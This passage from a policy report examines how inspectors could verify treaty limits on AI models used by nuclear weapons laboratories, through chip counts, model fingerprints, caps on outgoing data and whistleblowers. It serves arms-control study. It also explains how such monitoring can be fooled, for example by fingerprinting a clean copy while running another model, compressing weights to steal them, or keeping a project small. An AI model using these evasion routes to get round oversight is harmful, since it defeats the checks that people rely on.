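Britain and the United States practised managed access and joint measurements between 2000 and 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017). The two countries already share warhead secrets, so their exercises are weak evidence of what Russia or China would accept. IPNDV, a larger group of states with and without nuclear weapons, concluded in its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that several countries together should be able to monitor dismantlement,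 though tough challenges remained.

The covers used in managed access can hide violations as well as secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed-access rules also let the host log off its computers before inspectors arrive. That is reasonable at a chemical plant, but in an AI inspection, inspectors would need to check the computers themselves.

### What carries over to an AI model

Warhead inspections can work because the inspector wants to know something that isn't very secret, such as whether a container holds plutonium. An inspector checking a model on Venado would want to know whether anyone had used it to design a warhead, and could find out only by reading the secret conversations. Testing a model trained on Restricted Data is no easier, because any answer that proved the model contained a secret would also reveal it to the inspector.

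Some of the IAEA's other tools also work badly for AI models. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each tool could offer. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material and looks for gaps, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium, but a model leaves no physical residue.

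Inspectors could check only the model's surroundings, meaning where the computers are, how powerful they are, whether an installed model is the version the state declared, and how much data leaves the building.

### Declared sites and computing capacity

The simplest check is for a state to declare its weapons computers and let inspectors count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Most of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. A visit to Venado need not reveal much, because the number of its chips is already public and the laboratory could turn off the screens.

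Remote checks are less intrusive but poorly suited to weapons laboratories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can't be more than 100 kilometres away. The method doesn't work for chips on an air-gapped network, because they can't reply to outside servers.

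Counting chips sets an upper limit on what a site can do, but running a model needs very few of them. The 16 H100 chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 80 gigabytes of memory each:

16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes

That is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. A small design team could use such a model on a computer that its government would not have to declare under the treaty.

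The same problem applies to fine-tuning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. These checks cover AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 chips running for 60 days would use 1.44 million chip-hours. The weapons laboratories' largest model took 64 chips and 38 hours to train on a set of public papers, or about 2,400 chip-hours, roughly 600 times less. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models as a possible rule but concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

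Inspectors might be able to tell from a computer's cables whether it was training models or only running them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of about 128, with very slow connections between the groups. When many groups train a model together, they must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, but to run it they only need to send and receive text. For a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, the paper estimates that ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes a second and running the model needs only 85 kilobytes a second.

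Linking groups of chips with slow cables could block most large training runs without anyone looking at the data. This would stop Los Alamos from training a huge new model. But the laboratories' 64 chips would fit inside one group, so Los Alamos could still fine-tune a finished model on weapons data.

### A fingerprint for the installed model

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

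OpenAI could give inspectors a fingerprint of the o3 model it delivered to Los Alamos. If the laboratory's copy produced the same fingerprint, the inspectors would know that nobody had fine-tuned that copy on Restricted Data or anything else. They wouldn't have to read any weights or conversations. This is probably the most useful check, because it distinguishes a model that has only been used around secrets from one that has been trained on them. It would not show what engineers had asked the model or which documents they had given it.

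If a laboratory has trained a model on secrets, a matching fingerprint shows only that the model is the version the state declared. Every retraining would produce a new fingerprint, so inspectors could tell how often the model changed but not what it had learned. The laboratory could add a secret random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, so that a spy with a stolen copy could not use the published fingerprint to confirm that the copy was genuine.

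Inspectors also need to know that the string comes from the model in use. A dishonest laboratory could calculate it from a clean copy of o3 and run a different model for its engineers, much as a dishonest host could wire an information barrier to show green. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes either using security features in the chips to record which model they ran, or using separate devices to take fingerprints of all the data on the network. With either method, a neutral data centre that the parties built and guarded together would later check the records without showing them to anyone.

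Harack and colleagues take secret military work more seriously than most. They assume armed forces will use AI on state secrets and that future treaties may have to cover those uses. They think states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort, and that an emergency programme for a few key sites might take about a year. But they aren't sure anyone can build the neutral data centre. They also advise states to keep AI computers away from sensitive military equipment, though Venado is already inside a weapons laboratory.

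Inspectors could check a random sample of the records, so the neutral centre would not need to see every conversation. If a laboratory had falsified one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks would include at least one false record is:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

This calculation comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The method works well for a company's chatbot, but for Venado the sample would consist of conversations about nuclear weapons, and the United States would have to send them to a building that a rival helped design. American law on Restricted Data would almost certainly forbid that, however good the encryption.

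Cankaya and colleagues also designed a device that would sit on every cable into and out of a data centre and take fingerprints of the traffic. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, assuming inspectors physically monitor the building and nobody has hidden a transmitter inside. Secret work at an AI company is not much use if the results can't leave the data centre, but the device would constrain a weapons laboratory less, because a warhead designer at Los Alamos can read the results on site.

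### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on how fast data can leave a building works because a model is much larger than its answers. The time needed to copy something is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, and a connection of 1 megabyte a second:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
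|---|---|---|---|
| A model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| The laboratories' prototype with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each | 16 gigabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| Sandia's initial training set as plain text | 0.6 gigabytes | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| An adapter with 40 million weights, at two bytes each | 80 megabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A very long answer | 5 megabytes | 5 seconds | 8 minutes |

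At the slower speed, stealing the largest model would take years, giving guards time to notice. But the 5-megabyte answer, which could contain about 800,000 words, would take only eight minutes to send out. A limit strict enough to prevent that would also prevent most legitimate work.

Smaller models are harder to protect. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends that companies build limits on how much data can leave into their hardware, on the assumption that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That assumption is fair for o3 but doubtful for the laboratories' smaller prototypes. If a laboratory had trained only an adapter for an openly available model, a thief would need to steal only the adapter and could download the rest.

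Compression can also help someone steal a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per weight and repair the damage with further training. A trillion weights would then take up 125 gigabytes, and copying them at 10 kilobytes a second would take less than five months instead of more than three years.

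*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text also compresses very well, so a company could set a much stricter limit without inconveniencing its customers. In the strictest version, the most capable model would answer only yes-or-no questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full answer. This resembles the green and red lights of an information barrier, but repeated answers can still leak a secret. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to determine a secret dimension to about a thousandth of its range.

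A limit on the speed of outgoing data would also slow the laboratories' joint training. At 10 kilobytes a second, if each laboratory had to send 16 gigabytes in each of eight rounds, the transfers alone would take about 148 days. The laboratories would need a fast connection between their sites, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a limit works only if it applies to every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights.

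None of this stops someone from carrying out a drive, which is probably how a thief would take Venado's model, since Venado has no connection to the internet. OpenAI's representative brought o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases, and someone could carry it out the same way. Searches at the door would help against a spy, but inspectors could not rely on them to check the government's own promise, because the guards work for that government.

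### Checking particular promises

A state might promise not to transfer its weapons models abroad. Inspectors could not confirm this at the laboratory, because copying a model leaves the original in place. If they found a suspicious model in another country, they could compare its fingerprint with the declared ones, and a match would be excellent evidence of a transfer. But the recipient could avoid a match by changing one weight. A state could also keep the weights at home and send abroad the model's answers, or experts who had learned from it. Spies and defectors are more likely than inspectors to uncover a transfer. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA's checks on nuclear material would remain as a backstop.

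A promise to use weapons models only at declared sites is easier to check, at least in part. Inspectors could visit the declared computers, count the chips, install cameras and compare fingerprints. They could look for undeclared sites by tracking chip sales and electricity use, and a treaty could let them demand visits to suspicious buildings. These checks would give other states reasonable confidence that there was no undeclared supercomputer the size of Venado. They would not rule out a 16-chip computer in an ordinary office, so a state could cheat by keeping its project small.

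Inspectors could hardly check a promise not to use AI for new warhead designs. Maintaining existing warheads and designing new ones require largely the same calculations, so even with full records of a computer's activity, inspectors might not be able to tell which it was used for, and foreign inspectors would never get those records. A state could also describe work on a new warhead as a repair, or give the AI only harmless-looking pieces of the problem.

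The nearest parallel is a ban on certain AI research, which Scher and colleagues would enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studies of such checks could also serve as a guide for people who want to evade them. Whistleblowers are more useful against large projects than small ones. If each person on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be:

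- 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% with 20 people
- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% with 300 people

The chance per person is probably much lower at a weapons laboratory. The staff have passed background investigations, many believe in the work, and an American who told a foreign inspector about a warhead design could go to prison.

Other states would be more likely to notice a new warhead once it moved from computer design to production and testing. Satellites can photograph construction at weapons plants, foreign radars can track missile tests, and seismometers would detect all but the smallest nuclear explosions. These signs could appear years after the design work, and they would not show whether an AI model had helped with it.
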